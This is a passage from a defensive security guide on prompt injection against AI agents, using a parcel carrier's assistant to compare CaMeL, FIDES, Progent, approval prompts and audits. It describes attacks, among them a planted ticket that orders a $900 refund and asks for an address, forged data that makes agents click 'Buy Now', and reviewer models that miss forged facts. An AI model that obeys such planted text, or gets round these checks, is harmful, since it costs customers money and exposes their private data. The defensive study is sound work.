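Blocking links doesn't stop a model from repeating a false phone number. Software can compare phone numbers and bank details in a reply with the carrier's own list and remove any that don't match.

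### Citations and scanning

Source citations help mainly against false content. A customer may doubt a refund deadline cited to "message from a third party, March" and has more reason to trust one cited to a help page. Software should generate the citations from its record of the search results, because EchoLeak showed that a hijacked model can leave them out. The list will include chunks that didn't affect the answer, and many customers won't read it. Citations don't prevent an image leak, because the leak is complete before anyone looks at them.

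Scanning documents at ingestion runs the detector once per document instead of every time a customer asks a question, so the carrier can use a slower, more thorough one. Cisco says that document scanning "must be in place" to prevent indirect injection. Scanning is worth doing, but EchoLeak, ReLeak and the tests of adaptive attacks all show that scanners miss carefully worded text.

A scan also becomes outdated. When the carrier gets a better detector, it has to rescan the old tickets, or an attack that arrived in March will stay in the index. If the carrier has two million tickets and the detector wrongly flags 1% of them, each full rescan produces 20,000 false alarms. Checking these at two minutes each would take staff about 670 hours. The carrier could leave flagged tickets out of the index without checking them, but then the assistant would find nothing when some customers asked about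 a past claim.

### The ranking for version B

The carrier starts with the search filter rather than with limits on who can write tickets, because customers have to be able to complain. The filter keeps private tickets private and keeps one customer's planted text away from nearly everyone else.

1. **Search:** return only the logged-in customer's own tickets and the carrier's help pages, and filter before ranking.
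2. **Links and images:** display none that the model wrote, and let software add links to the help pages it retrieved.
3. **Help pages:** allow only named staff to edit them, and have staff rewrite useful fixes from old tickets before they enter the shared index.
4. **Trust tiers:** answer questions about rules from help pages alone, and leave out third parties' messages unless the customer asks about them.
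5. **Citations:** have software show the source and author of each retrieved passage.
6. **Scanning:** check tickets when they arrive and again after each major detector update, and leave flagged ones out of the search until someone has checked them.

Version A's controls on replies, spending and the staff tool still apply. A carrier with little time should complete the first two steps before launch and leave third parties' messages out of the search until it has built the tiers.

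## Autonomous agents: restricting actions by design

When a planted ticket hijacks version B of the parcel assistant, the carrier suffers a leak or a wrong answer. Version C reads the same tickets but can also issue refunds and rebook deliveries, so a single sentence misread as an instruction can cause it to send a payment. The same mistake can lead other agents to delete a folder or run an attacker's code on a company's server.

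Architectural controls therefore come first for applications that take actions, because they limit the damage a hijack can do instead of only making one less likely.

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) propose that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger an action that harms the system or its surroundings. They doubt that general-purpose agents can meet this goal with current language models. They recommend building agents for particular jobs, because a designer can then decide in advance which actions the job needs.

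### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns and apply them to ten case studies, which are worked designs rather than experiments.

The action-selector is the most restrictive pattern. The model only translates a request into one of a fixed set of actions, and the results never return to it. The carrier's set might include "show my last parcel" and "open the password page". A planted delivery note can't affect the model, because the model never reads it. A hostile customer can influence which action the model picks, but the set contains only actions that any customer may take. The pattern suits a customer service chatbot. It also works for an assistant that organises files on a computer, although the assistant loses most of its ability to search by meaning.

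With plan-then-execute, the model commits to a series of tool calls before it reads any outside text, and software refuses every other call. If a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to his boss, the plan contains one call to read the calendar and one to send the email. A hostile calendar entry can't add a third call, but it can change the body of the email. A looser plan, such as one that commits a file assistant only to finding and moving files, could still let an injection move private files to a public drive. The pattern suits email and calendar assistants, whose steps rarely depend on what a message says. It also suits agents that query databases, although they can't look at their results and decide to run another query.

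Map-reduce gives each document to a separate model call that has no tools and can return only a tightly limited answer, such as yes or no. A second step combines the answers. If the job is to find this month's invoices and send them to the accountants, an injection in one file can cause that file to be counted as an invoice, but it can't affect how the assistant treats any other file. The file assistant can use this pattern too, and so can systems that summarise product reviews or screen CVs. A hostile reviewer gains little more from an injection than from writing a glowing review, but the pattern doesn't stop him from posting many reviews.

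Map-reduce is a special case of the dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never receives untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's answers under names such as `$address`, and the privileged model handles only the names. When it calls the email tool with `$address`, the software fills in the real value. The attacker can still control that value. If the quarantined model drafts a reply to a hostile email, the draft may contain hidden data, or an injection aimed at the recipient's own assistant.

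Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the dual LLM pattern to half of their case studies: file, email, booking, CV-screening and programming assistants. For the programming assistant, the quarantined model converts other people's documentation into a strictly formatted description of functions, with limits such as 30 characters for a name. This leaves very little room for an injected instruction, but the assistant loses the explanations and examples that make documentation useful.

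In code-then-execute, the privileged model writes a complete program that can call tools and quarantined models. The program can include loops and conditions, so it can handle a request like "tell my regular collaborators I'm away" even if the number of collaborators isn't known beforehand. Untrusted text can't change the program, but it can change the values the program passes along, as in the calendar example. The pattern suits email and booking assistants.

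These five patterns do little about injections in the user's own message. Context-minimisation addresses them by deleting the message once it is no longer needed. If a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds an instruction to give a huge discount, the model first turns the request into a database query. Software then removes the request from the context window, and the model writes its reply from the query results alone. The user can still influence the query. For example, an injection could make a chatbot that answers questions from medication leaflets skip a warning, although every passage it displayed would be genuine. The other case studies for this pattern are a customer service chatbot and a medical diagnosis chatbot. In the diagnosis chatbot, an injection could remain in the model's summary of the patient's symptoms, so a stricter version deletes the summary as well.

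No single pattern is enough for version C, which has to deal with hostile customers as well as hostile senders.

### CaMeL and FIDES

The dual LLM pattern stops planted text from adding a tool call, but data can still leak through a call that was already in the plan. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a minimal example in which the hijacked quarantined model copies private notes into a reply, and a planned tool call then sends it. To prevent this, the software has to track where each piece of data came from and who may see it.

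CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) combines this tracking with code-then-execute. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposed extension, CaMeL's planning model reads the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes all the tool calls. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model and stores the answer in a variable. The answer never goes back to the planning model.

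Each variable carries a label that records its sources and its permitted readers. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy, a set of rules written as ordinary code. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) gives the example of a rule that blocks an email if it would send a confidential document to someone not permitted to read it. The rule works even if the quarantined model took the recipient's address from a hostile message.

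Microsoft researchers developed a similar system called FIDES. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, explain how its labels combine. If the software builds a new text from *x* and *y*, the result is trusted only if both parts were, and

readers(*xy*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

Suppose only the customer and the carrier may read a home address, while the customer, the carrier and the merchant may all read the parcel's tracking history. Only the customer and the carrier may then read a message containing both.

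FIDES checks two main policies before a tool call. The first requires a consequential call and its inputs to come from trusted data. The second allows a call to send data only to recipients who are permitted to read it. Developers can relax the first policy for particular inputs, for example by requiring a trusted recipient but allowing an untrusted message body.

In an ordinary agent, these policies would soon block almost everything. Once the agent reads a hostile email, everything it writes afterwards might be influenced by it, so software has to label all of it untrusted. FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted values from the planning model in variables and leaving trusted ones visible. The model might see an email's verified sender but not its body. Unlike CaMeL, FIDES doesn't need a complete program at the start, so the model can choose each step after seeing the trusted results of the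 previous one.

FIDES also lets the planning model query a quarantined model about hidden text and restrict the form of the answer. A yes or no carries one bit and a choice among eight options carries three, which is far too little to hold an instruction. The software records the restriction in the label, so a policy can allow an untrusted yes or no where it would block untrusted free text.

### A refund request with an injected ticket

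Suppose a customer using version C writes that her parcel arrived crushed and asks for the delivery fee back. A stranger has emailed the carrier about the same parcel, and the carrier's software has attached his message to her ticket. In the message, he tells the assistant to refund $900 to his card and send him the customer's address.

In a system like CaMeL or FIDES, the plan might look like this:

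```
shipment = look_up(tracking_number)
damaged = ask_quarantined("Does the ticket report damage?",
                          shipment.ticket, answer="yes or no")
if damaged:
    refund_delivery_fee(shipment.payment_id)
    send_email(account.email, template="refund issued")
```

1. The planning model writes the plan from the customer's request, the system prompt and the descriptions of the tools. It hasn't seen the ticket.
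2. The software looks up the shipment. It labels the payment ID as trusted, because only the carrier's payment system can write it, and the ticket as untrusted.
3. The quarantined model reads the ticket. Even if the stranger's message hijacks it completely, it has no tools, and the software accepts only a yes or a no.
4. Before the refund, the software checks the policy. The payment ID is trusted, and the function has no input for an amount or a card number. The yes came from untrusted text, which the carrier's policy accepts for delivery fees of up to $50.
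5. Before the email, the software checks the recipient, which comes from the customer's account. The template contains nothing from the ticket.

The stranger gets neither the money nor the address. Even if a badly designed plan had taken the recipient from the ticket, the policy would have blocked the email, because the recipient was untrusted and the stranger isn't allowed to read the customer's address.

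He can still influence the yes-or-no answer, which decides whether the refund happens. The carrier should therefore base the $50 limit on what it can afford to lose, not on how little information the answer contains. It would be better to take the damage finding from the depot's inspection record, which outsiders can't write to.

The `if` in the plan also lets untrusted text determine whether the refund function is called. The function's inputs are all trusted, so a system that tracked only those inputs would approve the call. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* shows that labels of this kind are not enough for every plan. CaMeL has a strict mode that also tracks such decisions. FIDES catches this case because the planning model has to read the answer before continuing, and the answer's label then applies to the refund call.

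Neither system prevents every indirect leak of private data. An outsider who can see which calls an agent makes may be able to infer private data from them, and Costa and colleagues accept this risk because preventing it would rule out too many useful tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a case where CaMeL's ordinary tracking misses what an observer can learn from a branch that the program didn't take. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's developers demonstrated two leaks of this kind and concluded that their system is vulnerable to them. An attacker usually gets far less data this way than from an email containing the whole record.

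Both systems treat the user's request as trusted, which is a bigger problem for the carrier because version C's users are members of the public. If one of them asks for a refund on somebody else's parcel, the planning model may write a plan to issue it. The refund function therefore has to check that the parcel belongs to the logged-in customer.

### Least privilege with Progent

CaMeL and FIDES require developers to rebuild the agent around them. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that sits between an existing agent and its tools. It enforces least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the permissions its current task needs.

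A Progent policy consists of rules that allow or forbid a tool call depending on the tool and its inputs. For example, a rule might allow refunds only when the amount is below $50. Rules that forbid a call take precedence over rules that allow it, and software blocks any call that matches no rule. An operator can write permanent rules for all tasks, while a language model writes further rules for each task from the user's request.

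The model may need to change these rules as the agent gathers information. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first, the policy allows only a search for that email. The list requires reading recent messages and posting a summary on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the model proposes rules that allow both. One of the recent messages contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker.

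Progent uses a solver, a program that can prove logical statements, to determine whether a proposed policy would allow any call that the current one doesn't. If it would, the change needs approval; otherwise Progent applies it automatically. The attacker's message may deceive the model that writes the policy, but the agent can't gain permission to forward the inbox unless someone approves the change. In tests, only 6% of policy changes needed approval.

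This guarantee depends on correct approvals. The Slack request and the attacker's request both arrived in emails, and both required new permissions, so whoever approves them has to tell them apart. Progent also can't prevent harm that an agent does with permissions the task needs, such as choosing an attacker's product from several valid options.

### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo, the benchmark used in the filter tests, has 97 tasks in four simulated settings: an office, a travel service, a bank and Slack. It combines these tasks with attacks that have 36 goals. Software checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attacker succeeded.

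Costa and colleagues ran FIDES with OpenAI's GPT-4o. An unprotected agent allowed 152 successful attacks, after the researchers removed cases the benchmark had misjudged. FIDES allowed 21 with its policy checks off and none with them on. An ordinary agent with the same checks also allowed none, but completed fewer tasks in most settings. The table shows how many tasks each agent completed without attacks, and the share of tasks whose steps depend on data the agent has to read first.

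| Setting | Tasks that depend on data | No defence | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 5% | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 10% | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Bank | 44% | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack | 43% | 93% | 20% | 48% |

The average completion rate across the four settings fell from 84% with no defence to 50% with FIDES. Some of this loss came from GPT-4o confusing variable names or making unnecessary calls. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, so newer models would probably lose less.

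The zero is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers labelled a data field as untrusted whenever at least one AgentDojo attack used it. An operator doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use. If the carrier forgot that senders can edit the "company name" on a shipment and labelled it as trusted, the software would enforce the policy perfectly and still let the attack through. Narisetty and colleagues think real deployments will fail at this initial labelling.

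CaMeL had a reported completion rate of 77% under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. None of the attacks it is designed to stop succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and about 2.7 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent.

Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% with GPT-4o, and Shi and colleagues report that the agent remained about as useful as before. On ASB, another benchmark of attacks on agents, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved malicious tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate tools.

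These runs approved every policy change automatically, to simulate a careless user. The solver therefore didn't block anything, and the low rates depended on a language model writing sensible rules. The first set of rules, written before the agent had read any outside text, alone brought the AgentDojo rate down to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the initial rules and each request for new permissions, no attack succeeded.

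The figures for the three systems can't be used to rank them, because the researchers used different models and measured usefulness differently. The figures also all come from tests with fixed attacks. Filters looked effective in that kind of test too, until Nasr and colleagues tried adaptive attacks on them.

### An attacker who knows the defence

Narisetty and colleagues ran one of the first independent adaptive tests of a defence outside the model. They tested Progent using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to act as the agent and write the policies. Their attack targeted the policy-writing model, the part of Progent that an attacker can deceive. It described the malicious action as a routine, already authorised step so that the model would add a rule allowing it.

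| Setting | Attacks, no defence | Fixed attack on Progent | Adaptive attack on Progent | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Office | 0% | 0% | 0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

The task columns show completion under the fixed attack and, like the other columns, are averaged over three runs. Adapting the attack didn't raise its average success rate against Progent. But the agent completed far fewer tasks in two of the three settings, and the system needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

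Progent may have done well partly because the attack was weak. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that making the instruction sound routine also made the agent less likely to follow it. The office results are not evidence for or against Progent, because the model ignored those attacks even without a defence. The researchers used only eight tasks per setting and wrote a single attack template by hand, whereas Nasr and colleagues used an automated search. Narisetty's team also works for LaunchSafe, which is building security tools of this kind, and the study is not peer-reviewed.

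A better reason to expect these defences to do well against adaptive attacks is that rewording an injection doesn't change a fixed limit on what an agent can do. The attacker has to use actions that the policy already allows, exploit a mistake in the labels, or persuade whoever approves new permissions. Narisetty and colleagues didn't test attacks that use only permitted actions, and they name this as the next experiment.

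### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

The strongest objection to these designs is that people want agents to read something and then act on it. Wang and colleagues reviewed 41 defences and concluded that 34 can't handle such tasks, because they treat the user's request as the only legitimate source of actions. For example, a programmer who tells an agent to install software by following its README file has deliberately authorised the agent to take instructions from a document, so a defence that blocks those instructions also blocks the task.

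Wang and colleagues built a benchmark called AgentPI to measure this, and ran it with GPT-4o-mini. Progent stopped nearly all attempts to switch the agent to an unauthorised tool, but the agent's usefulness score fell below 0.3 out of 1 even without an attack. The review had classed Progent among the seven defences that should support such tasks. Progent also did little against forged data that leaves the task itself intact, so approval and monitoring have to address that problem. The researchers didn't test CaMeL or FIDES.

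The FIDES results also support the objection. Many of FIDES's failures on bank tasks were intentional, because the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it.

How much this matters depends on whether an agent needs facts or instructions from untrusted text. An agent can often receive facts as restricted answers. For example, an assistant that checks emails for meeting requests can ask a quarantined model for a yes or no, then have it extract the date and participants into fixed fields. It can also have the model choose from a short list of actions, such as scheduling a meeting or forwarding the email. Costa and colleagues describe both methods but left restricted answers out of their AgentDojo tests, so the FIDES completion rates may understate how many tasks the design can complete.

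Instructions are much harder to handle safely because, if the text can specify any sequence of actions, no label can separate the author's instructions from those an attacker added to the same file. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* adapts the dual LLM pattern to agents that operate a computer through its screen, but says the pattern can't solve tasks whose required steps appear only in untrusted data.

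Other designs from 2026 recover usefulness by restricting fewer calls. The permitted-flow policy in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) lets an agent send data out if every recipient may already read it, and always allows calls that have no consequences. The carrier's assistant could then send a customer her own tracking history even after reading a hostile ticket. The policy limits leaks, but an injection could still make the assistant send something pointless or misleading to a permitted recipient. *The LLMbda Calculus* criticises CaMeL and FIDES for building the dual LLM split permanently into their architecture. It also warns that reviewers need to examine every exception that makes such a system easier to use, because each one weakens the guarantee.

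The remaining option is to ask a person for approval before the agent acts on untrusted text. This restores the most usefulness, but people who see too many requests start approving them without reading them.

The objection is serious for a general-purpose programming agent, and operators will have to accept either less usefulness or more risk. It is much weaker for version C. A parcel carrier's assistant needs facts from tickets and delivery notes, such as whether a parcel arrived damaged or which day suits the customer, but it never needs to follow instructions from a sender.

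### The limits for version C

The carrier doesn't need a system as elaborate as CaMeL. Version C has few functions and handles a few common types of request, so developers can write the plans themselves. The model's main job is then to select a plan, as in the action-selector pattern. A quarantined model reads tickets and delivery notes and answers in fixed forms. The limits in the functions themselves do most of the work:

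| Function | What the model supplies | What software enforces |
|---|---|---|
| Look up a shipment | Tracking number | Only parcels on the logged-in account, with no phone numbers, and free text only for the quarantined model |
| Refund | Tracking number, reason from a fixed list | Amount from the payment record, original card, one refund per parcel, $50 at most |
| Rebook a delivery | Tracking number, date, choice of address | Only addresses the customer has confirmed, and no parcels above a set value |
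| Send a confirmation | Choice of template | Only the confirmed email address, with no text or links written by a model |
| Save an account note | Choice of category | No free text from tickets or delivery notes |

The carrier should enforce these limits in its payment and shipping systems, using a credential that belongs only to the assistant. If the limits exist only in the assistant's code, another tool or a later update could bypass them. The carrier should also give the assistant only the functions it needs in a given conversation. When a customer asks about a late parcel, for example, software can leave out the function for changing addresses.

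The carrier might cap daily refunds at $100 per customer and $2,000 for the whole assistant. Attackers could then take at most $2,000 a day in refunds, however many attempts succeeded. They could still use up the allowance and leave honest customers without automatic refunds until the next day, so staff would have to handle those requests.

Some customers will find version C less capable than a general-purpose agent because it can't refund a $300 parcel by itself or send a parcel to a neighbour whose address isn't on the account. The carrier can pass these requests to its staff, along with the evidence they need to decide.

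## Autonomous agents: approval, monitoring and recovery

When version C of the parcel assistant passes a $300 refund request to a staff member, that person's approval is the last control before the refund is paid.

Approval stops an attack only if the approver can see what the software will do, whom it will affect, and whose text led to the request. The approver also needs enough time to check this, and few enough requests to keep paying attention. Approval prompts in current products often fail to meet several of these conditions.

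### How people respond to approval prompts

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* cites an earlier company figure of 93%. Most of the commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research firm to work on programming tasks. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, whose screening model can replace these prompts, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers refused only six that it missed, so the two together would have blocked 943.

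Anthropic was making the case for auto mode, and the testers may have been less careful than they would be with their own files. But real users don't seem to value the approval prompts much either, since a quarter of interactive sessions start with them switched off. Users do reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. They may think harder about a plan than about a single command, although many of those rejections probably had nothing to do with safety.

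Clearer prompts don't reliably stop people from approving actions they didn't request. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. The prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. The 34 people who had to decide on every action still allowed 96 of 238 oversteps, and 12 of them let the assistant read private messages. They spent about eight seconds on each decision. No real money or data was at stake, and some of them may have welcomed the extra help.

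Another group first set standing rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. This group saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but approved 67% of the oversteps they were asked about. Yan treats this comparison as exploratory because each person's rules determined which prompts appeared. Still, it suggests that showing people fewer prompts won't automatically make them more careful.

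Attention may also decline over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who reviewed code from AI agents on GitHub. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments per review fell by 22% between the first tenth of their reviews and the last tenth. Yu and colleagues think this looks like habituation but don't claim to have proved it. Better code from the agents could also explain both changes.

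Reviewers are poor judges of how closely they are paying attention. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people code from an agent, some of it with faults that the automatic checks didn't reveal. The participants fixed 28 of 71 such faults. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. After 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

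A visible failure made reviewers more careful, but perhaps only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden faults on the task right after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The samples are small, but a company shouldn't expect one incident or training session to keep its reviewers alert for long.

### Agent data injection

An attentive approver can still make the wrong decision if the agent supplies false evidence. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a form of indirect injection that leads agents to do this.

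In agent data injection, the model treats an outsider's text as a fact supplied by trusted software, such as who sent an email, which button is which, or what an earlier tool call returned. The attack doesn't need a planted instruction, because the agent continues with the user's task using the false information.

Choi and colleagues demonstrated this on three browser agents (Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser) and three programming agents (Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI). The last column describes the approval prompts in Anthropic's two products.

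| Agents | Where the attacker wrote | What the agent did | What the user saw before approving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | A product review | Clicked "Buy Now" while summarising reviews | That the agent wanted to click on the site, but not which button |
| Programming | A comment on a bug report | Ran a stranger's command as if a project maintainer had recommended it | The command, described as the maintainer's suggestion |
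| Programming | The description of a proposed code change | Accepted the change without reading its real code | The number of the change, but not its contents |

In the second case, the prompt showed the true action but gave a false source for it. A user who had asked for the maintainer's fix would have had little reason to refuse.

The researchers also measured success rates on a modified version of the AgentDojo benchmark, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the agent. Attacks that relied on planted instructions succeeded 0.2% of the time without added defences. Agent data injection succeeded in 49.1% of 108 attacks. A detector flagged none of them. A second model, which compared the agent's actions with the user's request, allowed 94 and referred 14 to a person. In 13 of those 14 referrals it gave an unrelated reason, which would have misdirected the reviewer.

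Some architectural defences did better:

| Defence | Success of agent data injection | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random tags on data fields | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Progent | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL, strict mode | 0% | 36.5% |

Random tags make it harder to forge a field because an outsider can't predict them, which is why OpenAI's Atlas browser resisted the "Buy Now" attack. Fixing the plan in advance helped only a little because the forged data fits into the approved plan, and 40.7% of attacks still succeeded. CaMeL in its normal mode let through 23.1% of attacks, which Choi and colleagues traced to a bug that dropped the "untrusted" label from some values.

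The attack also worked on all six models tested without an agent. It succeeded 31% to 43% of the time on structured records and 33% to 100% on web pages. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better, but low published success rates for ordinary injection are poor evidence that they will.

The researchers reported their findings to the vendors before publishing them. The Hacker News reported in July 2026 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had confirmed the attack was valid, but Choi said his team had "not been informed of any fix, whether shipped or planned". Nanobrowser had not replied. The Hacker News knew of no real attackers who had used the attack.

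Version C's refund function takes the amount and card from the payment record, so a forged delivery note can't change either. Requests that go to staff are more exposed, because a sender could write a note that the model misreads as a depot inspection. The model's summary for staff could then include a false statement that the depot had confirmed the damage. A careful employee who relied on that summary would probably approve the $300 refund.

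### Prompts that show the real action

Ordinary software should build the approval screen from the parameters of the pending call and the original records. For the disputed refund, it would show "$300 to the original card", "depot inspection: none recorded" and "damage reported in: sender's delivery note". The model's summary can appear below as an unverified explanation. Staff may still believe a false claim, but they can see that it came from the sender.

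The carrier also has to keep the number of approval requests low. If version C took 5,000 actions a day, reviewing each one for 30 seconds would take staff about 42 hours a day. If software sent them only 60 cases, they could spend three minutes on each, or three hours in total, with three employees reviewing 20 cases each.

To choose those cases, the carrier should ask whether it can reverse the action and whether a fixed rule can determine if the action is allowed. It shouldn't use approval as a substitute for a block. For example, if no legitimate request requires version C to export the customer list, the carrier should block the export, because asking staff to approve it only creates a chance that they will.

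### Delays, logs and rollback

Delaying an irreversible action can leave time to cancel it. The carrier could approve small refunds at once but send the payments the next morning, so that staff could cancel suspicious refunds overnight. Most customers would hardly notice, because card refunds are slow anyway. A delay works less well for a delivery change requested an hour before the van leaves.

Spending caps, such as the $2,000 daily limit on version C's refunds, also give staff time to react. Software can alert staff when the day's refunds reach $1,000 unusually early, or when blocked calls suddenly increase. Staff should be able to switch off refunds alone, so that customers can still track parcels during an investigation.

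AWS recommends tamper-evident logs, which reveal later changes, and says they should record an agent's reasons as well as its actions. The reasons are useful for debugging, but after agent data injection they would contain the attacker's false facts. The carrier's payment and shipping systems should therefore write their own logs, using credentials that the assistant doesn't have. These logs should include each call's actual parameters and the original text returned to the model, with its source.

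If logs record what each session read and did, staff who find a hostile delivery note can search for every session that read it and review the actions that followed. They also have to remove the note, or the next session that reads it may repeat the attack.

AWS also recommends rollback and compensation mechanisms. Rollback restores an earlier state, for example by cancelling a delivery change before the van leaves. Compensation is a new action that makes up for one that can't be undone, such as replacing a stolen parcel. Neither can make a leaked address private again, so an agent with recovery mechanisms still needs the limits on who may receive addresses.

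### From approval to audit

AWS describes people reviewing individual actions in its lower scopes and shifting towards regular audits as agents gain more freedom. Claude Code users seem to make a similar change on their own. Cosmic, relaying a study by Anthropic, reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so they are still watching it.

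Developers are also letting models approve agents' actions. In OpenAI's Codex, a second model can decide whether the agent may act outside its sandbox, the restricted environment it normally works in. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". OpenAI reports that the reviewing model approved 99.1% of these requests on internal traffic from March 2026, and that sessions stop for a person about 200 times less often than under manual approval. This gives people more time for the remaining decisions, but a reviewing model may accept the same forged facts as the agent. Choi and colleagues didn't test OpenAI's or Anthropic's reviewers.

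Audits suit version C's small refunds. Suppose version C approves 200 refunds a day, an attacker obtains ten of them, and staff check a random 20 before the payments go out. Staff have a 66% chance of seeing at least one of the attacker's refunds, or 88% over two days if the attack continues. They still have to recognise the refund as fraudulent. The audits should supplement alerts on unusual patterns.

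Auditors can become habituated too. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and checking long runs of approvals. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that reviewers not benefit from the output they approve. An employee whose bonus depends on closing claims quickly would be a poor choice to approve refunds. The carrier could also add a few fake requests each month to measure how many its staff catch. The software would never carry out these requests, even if someone approved them.

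### When a person has to decide

The evidence supports treating human approval as a last resort for frequent, small or reversible actions. People get worse at reviewing approval requests as the requests accumulate, while software applies a $50 cap as well to the five-hundredth refund as to the first. Asking staff to approve each small refund would add hours of work and stop few attacks.

Human approval is still essential for rare, irreversible actions that no fixed rule can decide. For example, a customer may have a good reason to send a valuable parcel to a new address, and software that refused every such request would block legitimate ones. Anthropic promotes auto mode but still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Anthropic's 13.6% result came from routine prompts during other work, so it doesn't show how well staff would review 20 important cases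 with independent records and several minutes for each.

Neither approach suits actions that are both frequent and irreversible. The carrier has to add a delay, reduce the possible loss, or remove the function.

### The approval rule for version C

Version C should ask staff only when a legitimate request exceeds its automatic limits:

| Request | Who decides | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Look up a shipment or send a standard confirmation | Software | The shipping and email systems log it |
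| Refund of up to $50, within the daily caps | Software | Payment goes out the next morning, after staff check a sample |
| Refund above $50, or any refund after a cap is reached | Staff | Payment goes out the next working day |
| Move an ordinary parcel to a confirmed address | Software | The customer gets a notice and can cancel until the van leaves |
| Move a valuable parcel, or any parcel to a new address | Staff, after calling the customer on the number in the account | The depot holds the parcel until staff decide |
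| Anything else | Nobody | Software blocks it and logs the attempt |

Before approving a large refund, staff check the depot's own inspection record or ask the depot to examine the parcel. If they haven't decided by the end of the next working day, the refund stays unpaid and the case goes to a supervisor. The assistant can't approve the request, shorten the delay or resubmit the request as several smaller refunds.

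## Why connecting models can multiply the attack surface

Version D of the parcel assistant has the same powers as version C, but an orchestrator divides the work among a retrieval model, a policy model and a payment model. Developers build pipelines like this because they expect specialised models working together to complete complicated tasks more often than a single model would.

Security researchers often warn that connecting models multiplies the attack surface, which is the set of places where an attacker can get text into a system or get an effect out of it. The warning rests on four premises:

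1. Each model adds places where untrusted text can enter.
2. Models accept one another's output without checking it.
3. Models have different powers, so an attacker who controls a weak one can borrow the authority of a strong one.
4. Shared memory, credentials and tools can carry a compromise from one model to another without any message between them.

Each premise holds for some pipelines, but none of them follows from the number of models alone.

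### Entrances and channels

If an operator splits version C into four models, outsiders' text still reaches them only through the chat, tickets and delivery notes. The operator adds another route when it gives a new model its own source of outside text, such as a web browser, or lets other companies' agents send messages to its models.

The operator can also fix less when its system receives messages from other companies' agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, classifies systems by who governs the agents. The carrier governs all four models in version D, so it can change any of them. If merchants' own agents started claiming refunds from version D, interactions between the agents could cause failures that no single company's controls would cover.

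Splitting the work among models adds internal channels. In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) represent a multi-agent system as a graph in which models are points joined by one-way connections. If *n* models can all message each other, there are *n*(*n* − 1) channels. If one of the *n* models is an orchestrator and every message goes through it, there are 2(*n* − 1). Six models therefore have 30 channels if all can message each other, and 10 if they communicate only through the orchestrator. With twelve models, the totals are 132 and 22.

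The number of channels is a poor measure of risk, because a channel that carries only tracking numbers counts the same as one that carries strangers' emails. Long lists of threats have a similar weakness. In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) list 193 main threats, which they drafted with generative AI and had an expert review, so the total counts attacks that someone can imagine, whether or not they work.

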